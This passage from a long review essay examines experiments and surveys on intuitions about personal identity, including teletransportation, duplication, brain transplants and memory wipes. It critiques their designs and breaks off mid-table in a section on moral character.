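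In 2009, 6.0% of respondents said there is no fact of the matter, a larger share than gave this answer to any of the other 29 questions. The figure may understate how many doubt that there is one, because someone who agrees with Parfit that only a choice of description remains could still lean towards "survival" as the better description.

Suppose instead that there is a fact about whether people survive teletransportation, and that everyone understood the question in the same way. Of the philosophers who chose between the two answers in 2020, 53% chose death, so at least 47% were wrong, and a professional philosopher's answer is not much of a guide to the right one. Bourget and Chalmers consider the argument that we should trust the majority of philosophers as we trust the majority of scientists on evolution or climate change. They don't endorse it, partly because philosophers arguably converge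 less over time than scientists do. Philosophers showed no sign of converging on this question in eleven years, and the gap between the two answers narrowed in the leading departments.

As a group, philosophers expected to be divided. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict the results, and 216 members of the target group did so. On average, they predicted that 54.5% of those who chose an answer would choose survival, and the actual figure was 53.7%. Individual predictions missed by an average of 15.6 points, but the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. A philosopher who writes that "anyone would say" the traveller survives may therefore be badly wrong even about her own colleagues.

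The division counts against both the mind reading and the body reading, since each leads us to expect a majority. Supporters of either can reply that philosophers' theories have distorted the concept they share with everyone else, but then they need evidence from people without such theories. The sceptical reading fits a little better, since it leads us to expect that many experts will decline to answer, and a quarter did. But in 2009, nearly as many were undecided as said the question was unclear or had no answer.

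The pluralist reading also predicts a division when the question doesn't say what is at stake. PhilPapers designed the 2020 format to make it easier to accept or reject several answers at once, so pluralists could easily say that the traveller survives in one sense and dies in another. Fewer than 3% of respondents can have endorsed both answers. Some pluralists may have written in their own view instead, as they did on other questions, and a person can use two standards without realising it. The pluralist reading also predicts that the division will shrink once the question specifies a concern, such as who should repay the traveller's debts or whether he should fear the trip. The survey can't test this because everyone got the same wording, which didn't specify a concern.

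## What the public says when one traveller, or two, step out

Most people who read about a single teletransporter trip treat the man who arrives as the man who left. When two men arrive, most say the traveller is both of them. The main evidence comes from six experiments by Weaver and Turri. These are better evidence about branching than about survival, because participants never learned that the machine destroys the traveller's body.

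### One arrival

Fifty people read the version of the first story in which Derek visits only his wife, while his mother greets a delivery person. Of these, 86% chose the description in which Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother. Participants who thought that the man on Venus wasn't Derek could have answered that someone else hugged both women.

But the story gives readers little reason to deny it. A device records the state of Derek's cells and brain, and the information travels through a wormhole to Venus and arrives "perfectly reconstituted in physical form". Derek's house on Earth is then empty. A careful reader could infer that the man on Venus is probably made of new matter, since only information made the journey, and that something must have happened to the body on Earth. The story mentions neither point, though, and the house would also be empty if Derek had left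 on an ordinary trip.

The rest of the wording suggests travel too. Derek says he wants to "visit" his wife, and she is happy to see him. The next question is where Derek is at the end of the story. Participants could tick "nowhere", but had no way to say he was dead.

The gap between the 86% and the 35% of philosophers who chose survival in 2020 therefore doesn't show that the public is more than twice as likely to think that people survive teletransportation. A quarter of the philosophers gave some other answer, while the participants had to pick one of the descriptions. Among philosophers who chose between the two answers, 47% chose survival, which leaves a gap of 39 points. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since a group of 50 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but the difference between the questions might. The philosophers' question contained the words "new matter"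 and "death", which didn't appear in the story about Derek.

In the sixth experiment, Weaver and Turri shortened the story and also left out the scanning. Derek enters the machine on Earth at exactly 2:00 pm, and a minute later a man of the same height and weight steps out on Venus and picks up the shirt that Derek left there. In the version with one arrival, 85% said that Derek retrieved the shirt and a maid retrieved his trousers from Mars, close to the 86% who said that Derek hugged his wife in the longer story. Since people answered similarly without knowing how the machine worked, readers of the longer story may not have been thinking much about scanning and rebuilding either. They may have accepted that a teletransporter transports people, as they would accept that a spaceship does.

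To compare the two groups fairly, an experimenter would have to give both the same story, one that states that the scanner destroys the body, and the same answer options.

### Two arrivals

Many philosophers have assumed that the ordinary idea of a person includes a rule that nobody can be in two places at once, which Weaver and Turri call the one-person-one-place rule. They quote the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who saw "no possibility whatever" that someone who divides could be both of the resulting people. If ordinary readers follow the rule, those who read that one man arrives on Venus and another on Mars should say that Derek is only one of them, or neither.

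Of the 50 people who read about two arrivals, 70% said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother, and 56% placed him on both Venus and Mars. Only one of the 50 people who read about a single arrival placed him on both planets. In the two-arrival group, 70% also agreed at least somewhat that both women hugged the same person who had just been on Earth. The group's average agreement was mild, at 4.08, where 4 meant "somewhat agree".

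The figures of 70% and 56% are not quite consistent. Thirty-five people said that Derek hugged both women, but only 28 ticked both planets, so at least seven said that he hugged someone on a planet where they did not place him. Some may have ticked one box and moved on. Others may have disliked all four descriptions and chosen the one that best fitted the happy greetings.

The result is still a problem for the body reading, which predicts that people will deny that either replica is the traveller. Someone who reads about a single arrival can imagine that Derek's own body somehow went through the wormhole. This is much harder to imagine when two full-sized men step out, because at least half of their combined matter must be new. The answers about two arrivals are therefore better evidence that people will accept a man made of new matter as Derek than the 86% figure is. These answers fit the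 mind reading well if people think a mind can continue in two bodies at once.

### Does the result depend on the story?

Weaver and Turri changed the story in five further experiments. The percentages below are for participants who read about two arrivals. This was everyone in experiments 3, 4 and 5 and about half the participants in the others.

| Experiment | Participants | Main feature of the story | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places |
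|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Derek visits his wife and his mother | 70% | 56% |
| 2 | 101 | Surgeons put half of his brain into each of two new bodies | 73% | 51% |
| 3 | 101 | He fetches clothes or children, and nobody greets him | 78% | 81% |
| 4 | 154 | The two men stay away for a second, an hour or a week | 80% | 77% |
| 5 | 100 | Both men gain weight, or one gains and the other loses | 77% | 88% |
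| 6 | 100 | The story is very short and gives exact times | 70% | 79% |

The second experiment replaced the teletransporter with surgery, because *Star Trek* may have taught people to play along with such machines and because a scan sounds harmless while surgery does not. Derek now has a wasting disease but a healthy brain. Doctors copy his memories and traits so that each half of his brain has a complete set, then put each half into a body grown from his own cells. Most readers again said that Derek hugged both women. Readers' agreement that both women were hugging the same person who had just had the operation averaged 3.82, which was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5.

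In the first two experiments, readers may also have named both men because the wife and mother did, or because they did not want either woman to lose him. In the third, no one greets the men. In one version, Derek needs a shirt from Venus and trousers from Mars; in the other, he needs to collect his infant daughter and son from the two planets. Two men of his height and weight do the fetching. 78% of readers still said that Derek did both jobs, with no detectable difference between the clothes and the children.

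The length of the men's stay didn't affect people's answers in the fourth experiment. In one version of the fifth, the man on Venus gains five pounds over a week while the man on Mars loses five, and this made no detectable difference either. The sixth was a check that people weren't just bored or confused by a long text. If the sceptical reading were right, at least some of these incidental changes should have moved the answers substantially, but none clearly did. These results count less against the pluralist reading, because the questions in every version were about where Derek was and what he did, not whether he should dread what would happen to one of the men or whether both would owe his debts.

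The last four experiments are weakened as tests of branching because each story ends with only one man. After collecting the shirt and the trousers, both men step back into their machines and ask to go to the house on Earth, where one man steps out holding the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other.

This makes the story more like another of Parfit's cases, in which he can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. During a maths exam he divides his mind, tries a different method in each half, then reunites it to write down the answer. Parfit thought it natural to say that both streams of thought were his, partly because he soon had one mind again, but "intolerable" to say this of two bodies living at opposite ends of the earth. Weaver and Turri argue that their results contradict him, since people gave the same verdict about two bodies a planet apart for a week. But their readers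 knew that a single man had come home with both garments, which is a good reason to say that one man fetched both.

Only the first two experiments end with two men, and in those, just over half of readers placed Derek in both locations. In the other four, between 77% and 88% did. Some of this difference probably comes from the question. Weaver and Turri first asked people to tick every place where Derek was at the end, and later asked them to say yes or no to whether he had been in each place at any point. Either the new question or the reunion of the two men in the later stories could have raised the numbers, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. Weaver and Turri say that people might answer differently if the two men lived apart for decades or developed different beliefs and memories.

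None of the six experiments reproduces Parfit's Branch-Line Case, in which one man never leaves Earth and another appears on Mars. In the teletransporter stories, both men are new arrivals, and neither has a better claim to be Derek. Most people might still agree with Parfit that the man on Mars in the Branch-Line Case is clearly someone else.

### Why two answers can be one too many

Call Derek before the trip A, the man on Venus B and the man on Mars C. Suppose A is numerically identical to both B and C. Identity works in both directions, so B is also A. Identity is also transitive, so since B is A and A is C, B is C. But in one of the stories B has gained five pounds and C has lost five, and they are millions of miles apart. Someone who says that A is B and A is C, but that B is not C, contradicts himself.

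Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, count the answers about Derek as evidence that people violate transitivity. The answers alone don't show this, because a reader can avoid the contradiction by accepting that B is C. Derek is then one man who is on both Venus and Mars and is heavier in one place than the other, just as a road can be wide in one town and narrow in the next. This breaks the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time, but it is consistent with transitivity.

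Most of Weaver and Turri's participants seem to have answered in this way. In the fourth, fifth and sixth experiments, 82%, 78% and 88% of those who read about two arrivals agreed at least somewhat that the same person retrieved the shirt and the trousers. These people accepted the odd claim that one person can be in two places at once, but they did not say that Derek was two different people.

Some philosophers instead avoid the contradiction by holding that two people shared Derek's body before the trip and that the machine only separated them. On this view, B and C were always different people, and "Derek" was a name for both. Woike and colleagues mention such views but think it unlikely that many participants hold them.

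An experimenter can show a real violation of transitivity only if the same participant says that the traveller is the first arrival, that the traveller is the second, and that the arrivals are two different people. Woike and colleagues came closer to this by asking participants whether they would be person A, whether they would be person B, and whether they would be two people.

### When the arrivals are not alike

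In their scenario, you are travelling through hyperspace when the universe briefly overlaps with a parallel one. The travel agency tells you that two people will come out at your destination, "while you will no longer exist in your present state". Each of five things will go to one person or the other: your body and appearance, your personality and psychology, your memory and knowledge, your friends, and your possessions. Whatever a person doesn't get from you comes from a randomly chosen stranger of your age and gender. Each participant saw one of the 32 possible divisions.

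Woike and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person continues as the closest of the later candidates, if that candidate is close enough. If two candidates tie, the original person is neither of them. Nozick didn't say what makes a candidate close. He thought that people weigh features differently, and that each person's weighting helps to determine who that person will be. Woike and colleagues tried to measure these weights in their experiments.

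In the first study, 704 participants from the United States imagined having to divide $100,000 in insurance compensation for the accident between the two people before they emerged. Participants gave more to whoever had their memory and more to whoever had their personality. Who had their body, friends or possessions made no significant difference.

However, the way participants divided the money was only a rough measure of whom they identified with. The most common choice was an equal split, which some participants said was only fair. Another 87 tried to make up for what one of the two had lost, although the money was meant to compensate the traveller. Someone who splits the money equally may identify with both people or neither, or may think it rude to leave one with nothing.

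In the second study, 821 participants had to decide which of the two would receive an inheritance that nobody could divide. Woike and colleagues fitted the choices to an equation in which p is the probability of choosing person B:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.39 + 2.25 × memory + 1.32 × psychology + 0.45 × body + 0.37 × friends + 0.17 × possessions

Moving the traveller's memory from A to B multiplied the odds of choosing B by about 9.5. Moving the personality multiplied them by 3.7, and moving the body by only 1.6. Moving possessions had no reliable effect.

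The equation gives B a 76% chance of inheriting if B has the memory and personality while A has the body, friends and possessions. If B has only the memory and A has the other four features, B's chance is still about 47%. On average, people gave memory nearly as much weight as the other four features combined.

These weights favour the view that people identify the traveller by the mind. They do not rule out a role for the body, partly because the scenario didn't say which of the two people had the traveller's brain. Participants who think that memories need a brain to hold them might assume that the brain goes wherever the memories go, so a choice based on memory could also be based on part of the body.

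Participants then rated several statements about what had happened to them. In the second study, average agreement was 3.42 with "You have survived the incident" and 1.73 with "You do not exist after the incident". The agency's warning that they would no longer exist in their present state evidently didn't persuade most people that they would die. Yet agreement that they were the same person as before averaged only 2.02. This may be because each of the two people had lost some of the traveller's features, and "the same person" can mean a person with the same characteristics.

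Woike and colleagues report that many participants identified with both people, but on average participants rejected the statement that they had become two people. Responses were sharply divided, with some participants agreeing strongly and a larger number disagreeing strongly. Replacing the money with an indivisible inheritance did not significantly change responses to this statement, so the idea of being two people probably did not come from the invitation to share out the money.

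Some participants who agreed with the statement "You are two people after the incident" may have meant that two people had taken their place, not that they were both of them. Those who agreed were somewhat more likely to identify with the person they otherwise identified with less (a correlation of 0.35), as one would expect if they thought they were both. But they were also somewhat more likely to say that they no longer existed (0.26). Believing that the traveller is gone and two new people are here does not violate transitivity.

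Participants here were also much less likely to name both arrivals than Weaver and Turri's readers were. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ in many ways, including whether the traveller is Derek or the participant. Another difference is that Derek's replicas are exactly alike when they arrive, while each of the two people who leave hyperspace has something the other lacks. Perhaps people name both arrivals only when they can find no reason to prefer one.

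Part of Woike and colleagues' evidence supports this explanation. In the first study, participants agreed less that they were two people, and divided the money less evenly, when the same person had both their memory and their personality. When one person had the memory and the other the personality, more than half of participants split the money roughly equally. In the second study, participants found it harder to choose an heir when these two features went to different people, and those who found the choice harder were more inclined to identify with both. The five pounds that Derek gained on Venus don't count against the explanation, because a small change in weight is no reason to think he is the man on Mars instead.

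If the explanation is right, Weaver and Turri's 70% is weaker evidence against the one-place rule than it seems. Some participants may have named both replicas because they had no reason to prefer one, rather than because they believed a person can be in two places. To test this, an experimenter could leave Derek's original body on Earth, or let one replica arrive an hour before the other, and see how many people still name both.

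### Copied animals and copied minds

Weaver and Turri got the idea for their experiments from research on animals and objects. In a study by the psychologists Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman (2006), adults imagined that a device had turned one animal into two duplicates, and many judged that both were the original. Rips (2011) found something similar when people imagined an iceberg splitting in two. Icebergs have no minds or memories, so people's willingness to call both the original may have little to do with any special view about persons or minds. This is a problem for anyone who takes the answers about Derek as direct support for the mind reading.

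It is unclear what the duplicates in the animal study were made of, which makes the study less useful for understanding teletransportation. Weaver and Turri say the device destroyed the original animal's matter, while Woike and colleagues say the duplicates contained particles from the original. A participant who thinks an animal must keep at least some of its matter could accept the duplicates on the second description but not on the first.

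Children seem to treat minds and bodies differently when they think about copying. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Bruce Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Paul Bloom staged duplications of a hamster for children, including five- and six-year-olds. Woike and colleagues report that the children expected fewer of the hamster's mental than bodily properties to pass to the copy. If the experimenters stressed the first hamster's identity by naming it, the children were even less likely to expect the copy to have its memories of particular events. Weaver and Turri cite the study as further evidence that people don't limit an individual to one place.

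The children's doubts suggest a possible problem with the adult experiments. Participants are told that the replica has all of the traveller's memories, but any adults who share the children's assumption may not fully believe this, especially when the story is about a named person. Adults who deny for this reason that the replica is the traveller wouldn't be judging identity by the body. They might think that a person goes where their mind goes, but doubt that the machine has sent the mind. Experimenters could test this by asking participants what they think the replica remembers before asking who he is.

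### Asking the public directly

Polls that ask the public whether a teletransported person survives or dies seem to be rare. NEWS1130's *Will we have teleportation in 50 years?* (2014) reports a poll from that year by the Pew Research Center and *Smithsonian* magazine, in which almost 40% of people thought that we would be able to teleport objects within fifty years. Someone could expect this and still refuse to be teleported. In *Does the Star Trek transporter preserve personal identity?*, DaveC426913 asked members of a physics forum something close to whether the person survives, but only 17 people voted. The machine he described also converts crew members into energy and back, so it isn't clear that they are rebuilt from new matter.

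There is more research on public attitudes to mind uploading, but it concerns whether people approve of it. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues report four studies with 952 participants in the United States and Finland. Everyone read about a scientist who fills his brain with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy the workings of each. In most versions, the copy goes to a computer. When the machines finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal". One study also used an android body, a chimpanzee and an artificial brain as destinations, and the destination made no detectable difference to approval.

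In another of the studies, 221 visitors to a Finnish library read that the scientist's brain activity had stopped. Some read that his heart had stopped too, and others that it kept beating. The two groups approved of his actions about equally. Laakasuo and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't see uploading as dying. But the brain stops in both versions, so a reader who thinks a person dies when their brain does would think the scientist died in both. Participants also read that the scientist wakes up, which tells them that he survived. And someone could believe that he died and still approve, because he experimented only on himself and knew what he was doing.

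The same study asked about attitudes to suicide, but its conclusion seems to conflict with its description of the scoring. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people who condemn suicide were more likely to approve of uploading, which would be strange if they thought of uploading as a way of killing oneself. The questions included "People should have the right to take their own lives", and according to the paper, higher scores mean greater approval of suicide. Those scores were positively related to approval of uploading. If that description is correct, people who accepted suicide were more likely to approve of uploading, which is the opposite of the stated conclusion. The relation was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for people's broader moral values.

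People in this study who were more anxious about death tended to approve of uploading. This fits the idea of survival better, since they may have seen uploading as a way to go on living. In all four studies, people more familiar with science fiction also tended to approve. People who have watched many characters wake up in new bodies may find it easier to accept the scientist's awakening, and perhaps Derek's arrival on Venus.

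*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 1,007 people, compared approval of uploading with beliefs about the afterlife. Average approval on a seven-point scale was 4.58 among people who thought the conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed it survives. Perhaps the believers doubted a computer could receive a soul, as someone with a further-fact view might. They may also have seen less need for a machine that offers immortality if they already expected it.

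The researchers chose a story in which the body dies so that participants would not think there were two copies of the same mind. This avoided the case that makes philosophers doubt that the copy is the original. The researchers also didn't ask whether the scientist in the computer was the man whose body lay on the floor.

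## Memory against body in transplant and brain-wipe experiments

When people in the hyperspace experiments had to choose an heir, they mostly chose whoever had the traveller's memories. But nobody in that story was about to be hurt, and Williams (1970) argued in *The Self and the Future* that the prospect of pain can reverse this judgment. He described the same operation in two ways, one that makes it natural to think that a person goes where their mind goes, and another that makes it natural to fear pain in a body whose mind has been wiped. Experimenters later presented versions of both to the public.

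### One operation described twice

In the first description, A and B enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains. Williams calls the two resulting people the A-body-person and the B-body-person, to avoid saying who they are. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that one of the resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured. He asks A and B to choose, on selfish grounds, which person should get the money and which should be tortured.

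Suppose A wants the B-body-person to get the money and B wants the A-body-person to get it. The experimenter then gives the money to the A-body-person and tortures the B-body-person. The B-body-person has A's memories, so he complains that he asked for the opposite. The A-body-person remembers making the choice that B made. It seems that B got what he wanted and A did not, which makes sense if they have changed bodies. Williams gets the same result if A had hoped to leave his anxiety behind with his old body. The B-body-person would report that he still had it, and the A-body-person would not know what anxiety the experimenter meant.

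In the second description, someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning and everything else, and you will seem to remember a different past, which he will copy from another living person's brain. Williams thinks none of this should make you less afraid. If you were going to be on top of a mountain tomorrow but cured of your fear of heights, you would have less to dread, because that harm depends on your psychology. Physical pain, however, hardly depends on character or belief. Williams suggests that the fear of torture rests on the principle that no change to your mind rules out your being in pain later, unless it leaves you unable to feel pain at all.

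The second description covers what happens to A's body in the first but leaves out what happens to B's. The A-body-person and the B-body-person are two different people, so A cannot be both. He has a selfish reason to fear the torture of his old body only if he has not moved to B's.

An obvious objection is that the torturer misleads you by leaving out the person you will become. Williams answers with a series of six cases, each ending with the torture of the A-body-person:

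1. A loses all his memories.
2. He loses his memories and his character changes.
3. His character changes and he acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. His new character and memories fit B's life.
5. The machine copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. The machine also puts A's information into B's brain.

Few people would deny that A should fear the pain in the first case. Williams cannot see how the later changes to A's mind could remove the reason for fear, and the sixth case adds only something that happens to B. Anyone who says that A has moved to B's body in the sixth case must explain where A is in the fifth. Williams argues that the A-body-person is exactly the same in both cases, so if he is not A in the sixth, he is not A in the fifth either. Nobody else in the fifth case has a better claim to be A, so on this view A must have stopped existing between the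 first case and the fifth, and it is hard to say at which step.

One could reply that some of these cases are borderline, or that we may call the A-body-person "A" until a better candidate appears. Williams thinks this might suit a lawyer who has to assign property, but it doesn't help A, who wants to know whether he will be in pain and cannot half expect it. Williams leans towards passing the pain to the B-body-person, though he admits this would be risky. He suspects that the first description is convincing partly because the experimenter arranged such a neat exchange, although the same machine could have produced two people with A's memories.

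Williams also noticed that he had told the first story in the third person and the second in the first person. The third-person story led people to think about minds and the first-person story led them to think about bodies, the opposite of what one might expect. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, notes that much of the later discussion has been about how to interpret this. If the change from "he" to "I" explains the two verdicts, it would be a framing effect, like preferring an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate.

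### Transplants and painful injections

Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips (2005) tested something close to the first description in *Individuals and Their Concepts*. In their story, doctors move a patient's brain into a new body, and the old body is gone. The brain either keeps the patient's memories or loses them. Participants were more likely to judge that the patient had survived if the memories remained. Tierney and colleagues describe a similar result from 2007: people tended to say that a robot with Jack's brain was still Jack only if the brain retained his memories.

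Nichols and Bruno (2010), in *Intuitions about personal identity*, repeated the transplant experiment with a scale from 0 to 9. Average agreement that the patient survived was 5.95 with the memories preserved and 4.09 without them. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are within a point and a half of the midpoint, 4.5. Most participants could have thought that the patient survived even without the memories, since the average would also be about 4.09 if six in ten had answered 5 and the others had averaged 2.7.

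People seem more certain when the question is abstract. According to Tierney and colleagues, Nichols and Bruno asked what is required for some future person to be you, and over 70% of participants mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality. Over 80% disagreed with the claim that the future person could be them without having any of their memories.

For the second description, Nichols and Bruno asked people to imagine an operation that would permanently eliminate their thoughts, memories and personality traits, after which doctors would give them a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that "you will feel the pain". A person must exist to feel pain, so if the samples were at all alike, many of these answers must conflict with the abstract ones.

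The conflict remained when Nichols and Bruno told both stories in the first person, then both in the third, so Williams's use of "he" in one story and "I" in the other doesn't explain it. The transplant also gives the patient a new body and the brain wipe does not, so people who answer differently may be responding to that difference. The failed transplant and the brain wipe make the most revealing comparison, because in both the original brain continues without its memories. People leaned slightly against saying that the patient survived the failed transplant, but strongly expected to feel the pain after the wipe. The new body could explain this difference, but so could the wording, since one question was about survival and the other about pain.

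Tierney and colleagues think that people imagine future pain without considering their character. In one experiment, 132 people read either that a person's core identity changes greatly around the end of college or that it stays much the same. They then imagined having a root canal in a week or in a year and rated how anxious they felt about it now. The delay had a large effect on their anxiety, but the passage about identity had no detectable effect. In a separate experiment, a similar passage did change how much punishment people thought they deserved for cheating a year earlier. This fits the pluralist reading, which holds that fear of pain and responsibility can follow different standards. But growing up after college is a much smaller change than losing every memory, so we can infer little from this result about Williams's more extreme cases.

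In *Folk concepts of person and identity* (2016), a reply to Nichols and Bruno, Berniūnas and Dranseika present new evidence that people do not treat memory as necessary for survival. They argue that people may judge that an individual is still there after a transformation even if they no longer class that individual as a person.

### Majorities for survival in every condition

Nichols and Bruno had not told anyone about a brain wipe in which the body failed to continue too. Latham and colleagues, in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, added this case and tried to find out whether the pain itself was changing people's answers. They varied three things, which gave them eight versions of the story:

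- the operation, which was either a brain transplant into a new body or a brain wipe to prevent an infection
- whether it succeeded or failed
- whether painful injections followed

A successful transplant preserves the patient's memories, values and beliefs, but a failed one does not. The brain wipe removes them whether it succeeds or fails, and a failed wipe also ends bodily continuity. Every version was written in the first person, and each participant read only one.

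Latham and colleagues recruited 1,517 US residents online. They excluded 165 who didn't answer the questions and 619 who got one of two comprehension questions wrong, leaving 733. Those who had read about injections then had to answer yes or no to "will you feel the pain?", and the others to "Do you survive the procedure?"

In all eight conditions, a significant majority said that they would survive, including after a transplant that lost their memories and after a brain wipe. Latham and colleagues conclude that the public does not hold the contradictory views attributed to it. If people think they survive with or without their memories, they are not treating memory as necessary for survival in one story and unnecessary in the other.

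Losing one's memories still made a difference. Among participants asked whether they survived the transplant, significantly fewer said yes when it failed. The test statistic implies a gap of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points if the two groups were about equal in size, given that a majority in each said they survived. Failure had an effect of about the same size among participants asked whether they survived the brain wipe, where it meant losing the body after the mind had already gone. So a sizeable minority treated memory or the body as important.

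Whether the operation failed had no detectable effect on the answers of people asked if they would feel the pain. Latham and colleagues suggest that pain counteracts the effect of failure. They found no significant effect of pain after successful operations, although the transplant result narrowly missed their threshold, which was adjusted for the number of tests. If pain made no difference, a result at least that large would occur about seven times in a thousand.

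### Three attempts to shift the answer

In their second experiment, Latham and colleagues tested three explanations for why people so readily said that they survived. They recruited 2,311 people and kept 1,109. The new groups read altered versions of the transplant and brain-wipe cases, and the researchers compared their answers with those from the first experiment.

People may have assumed that their stream of consciousness continued even after every memory had gone. Nichols and Bruno had noticed that some participants cited the continuity of experience to explain their answers about pain. Latham and colleagues therefore told people in the failure conditions that no stream of consciousness connected their mental states before and after the procedure. Most people still answered yes, with no detectable change from the first experiment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a participant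 might think that dreamless sleep or a general anaesthetic also interrupts the stream of consciousness. Having lived through many such gaps, she has no reason to treat this one as fatal.

A second possibility was that people had no way to think of the patient who wakes up as a new person. Someone is clearly in pain after the injections, and if the story mentions only "you", it is natural to conclude that the pain is yours. The altered stories let readers think of the patient as a new person, called "Computer Name" in the questions. Readers first answered whether Computer Name would wake up or feel the pain, and then answered "Are you Computer Name?"

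Latham and colleagues count the first answer as the judgment about survival. This is a mistake, because a participant can say that Computer Name wakes up while believing that she herself is dead. The second question is a better measure, and the closest any of these experiments came to asking about numerical identity. A modest majority, 62.5% of the 392 participants, said that they were Computer Name. This figure combines successful and failed operations, so we can't tell from it how many people think they are still there after losing everything.

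The third explanation was that people deferred to the doctors in the story. Doctors who offer an operation as your "only chance for survival" imply that it can save you. Latham and colleagues replaced the doctors with scientists who did not care whether the patient survived. Most people again answered yes, and the change made no detectable difference.

The scientists' version also fixes a weakness in the first experiment, where the comprehension question was about what the doctors expected the procedure to do. Participants who missed the sentence about the failed transplant could still answer that question correctly and then say that the character had survived. In the scientists' version, the question was about what the procedure had done. A majority still said that the character had survived, so the result was not simply due to readers who had missed the failure.

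### Do people require very little for survival?

Latham and colleagues suggest that people have a minimal notion of survival. Some people may believe in a featureless soul that could continue without the memories or the body. Others may think that keeping either the memories or the body is enough, and that neither is necessary. People might also use three concepts: a minimal one, one connected to responsibility and prudence, and one for tracking people by their bodies. A failed operation would then satisfy fewer of these concepts than a successful one, which would explain why fewer people said yes. They conclude that they have found no special cognitive bias in judgments about personal identity, but they leave open more general doubts about thought experiments.

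More than half of each sample was excluded, which could have biased the results. Some of these people were probably clicking at random. Each comprehension question had four options, so a random clicker had a one in sixteen chance of passing both. Even if everyone who failed in the first experiment had been guessing, only about 40 other guessers would have passed, too few to produce the majorities. But others may have read the complicated story and misunderstood it. They were excluded after being assigned a version, so if some versions were harder to follow, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the story they read. Latham and colleagues point out that 33% and 44% of the students in Nichols and Bruno's pain experiments misunderstood the case, and that the results were the same with or without them. This is reassuring about wipes that go as planned, but Nichols and Bruno didn't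 test any other kind.

A more serious problem is that the researchers changed the question whenever they added the pain. Meier compares this to giving patients two new drugs at once, after which nobody can tell which one worked. The pain question could have produced the pattern by itself, because "will you feel the pain?" suggests that you will be there when the injections begin. The answers support this suspicion, since people asked about pain were no less likely to say yes when bodily continuity was lost, even though fear of pain follows the body on the pluralist reading. Perhaps they applied no standard of identity and simply accepted that the patient in the story was still "you".

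The question "Do you survive the procedure?" has a different problem, because in a hospital a patient survives an operation if she is alive at the end of it, even if she wakes with total amnesia. Participants who answered yes for this reason may have meant only that the patient was still alive, and need not hold a minimal theory of persons. There was also no version in which the patient plainly died, so it is hard to know how many participants would have said yes to almost anything.

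For teletransportation, the most important problem is that the surgeons move the brain. Latham and colleagues say that neither psychological nor bodily continuity holds after a failed transplant. But the brain in the new body is still the patient's own, and according to *Sameness and the self*, the common intuition about brain transplants is that the person goes with the brain. Anyone who holds this view should say yes after a transplant, whether or not the memories survive. The view also explains why people say yes after a successful wipe, so it covers six of the eight conditions. A person who holds it requires quite a lot for survival.

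| Case | Memories and character | Original brain | Rest of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful transplant | Kept | Kept | Replaced |
| Failed transplant | Lost | Kept | Replaced |
| Successful brain wipe | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| A's move to B's body in Williams's exchange | Kept | Left behind | Left behind |
| Teletransportation | Kept | Replaced | Replaced |

Williams's own exchange is closer to teletransportation than any of the experiments, because his machine moves information and leaves each brain in its skull. He mentions a transplant as a more radical way to make sure that the memories are real, but adds that his argument may not need it. The experimenters used the transplant, so their participants never had to judge someone who had all of the patient's memories and none of the patient's brain. The results show that memory makes a difference when the brain continues, but not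 whether memory is enough without the original brain.

The results still fit poorly with the mind reading, because only a minority in each of Latham and colleagues' conditions said the person was gone once memory and character had disappeared. They fit the body reading better, if "body" can mean the brain. The abstract questions and the root canals give the pluralist reading some support, but the injections give it less, because the pain question may have prompted the answers people gave.

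### What a clean experiment would vary

A better experiment would vary the memories and the brain separately. In four versions, the patient's old body would be destroyed and someone would wake in a new one, with either the patient's brain or a new brain, and either all or none of the patient's memories and character. The version with the memories and a new brain would be teletransportation without the travel. The version with neither the memories nor the brain would show how many people say the patient survives when only a stranger wakes up. A fifth version would show how many say so even when nobody wakes up.

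Whoever wakes up would receive the same injections in every version. All participants would answer the same questions in random order: whether anyone feels the pain, whether the person who feels it is them, and whether they have survived. The comprehension check would cover what happened in the scenario, and the researchers would report each version's results with and without the participants who failed it. They could also show some participants two versions a week apart to check for contradictory answers.

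If people judge survival by the mind, they should accept someone with a new brain and the old memories as the same person about as readily as they accept someone after a successful transplant. They should reject that person if they judge by the body, and instead accept the one whose own brain has been wiped. If Latham and colleagues are right that some people believe in a featureless soul, a good number should say that they survive even when the brain and the memories are both new, and that the person who feels the pain is them.

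## What people mean by "the same person", and whether duties follow

Even when a story is well designed, participants may not understand the question "Is this the same person?" in the way the experimenter does. A woman whose husband comes back from a war cruel and withdrawn may say that he isn't the man she married, but she won't doubt that he still owns half the house.

If participants answer by similarity instead of numerical identity, experiments on change may exaggerate how readily people think someone is gone, because a patient who wakes up without a conscience is very unlike his earlier self. The same tendency may lead experiments on copying to exaggerate how readily people think someone has survived, because a replica is exactly like the traveller.

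### Losing one's moral character

Much of the argument about this ambiguity concerns changes in moral character. In 1848 an iron rod shot through the skull of Phineas Gage, a mild-mannered railroad worker. He became impulsive and foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) investigated which mental changes lead people to say such things.

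In their first study, 148 Americans read about Jim, who injures his brain in a car accident. Surgeons replace the damaged parts with other brain tissue. Each participant read one of five outcomes and rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

| Jim after the operation | Average rating |
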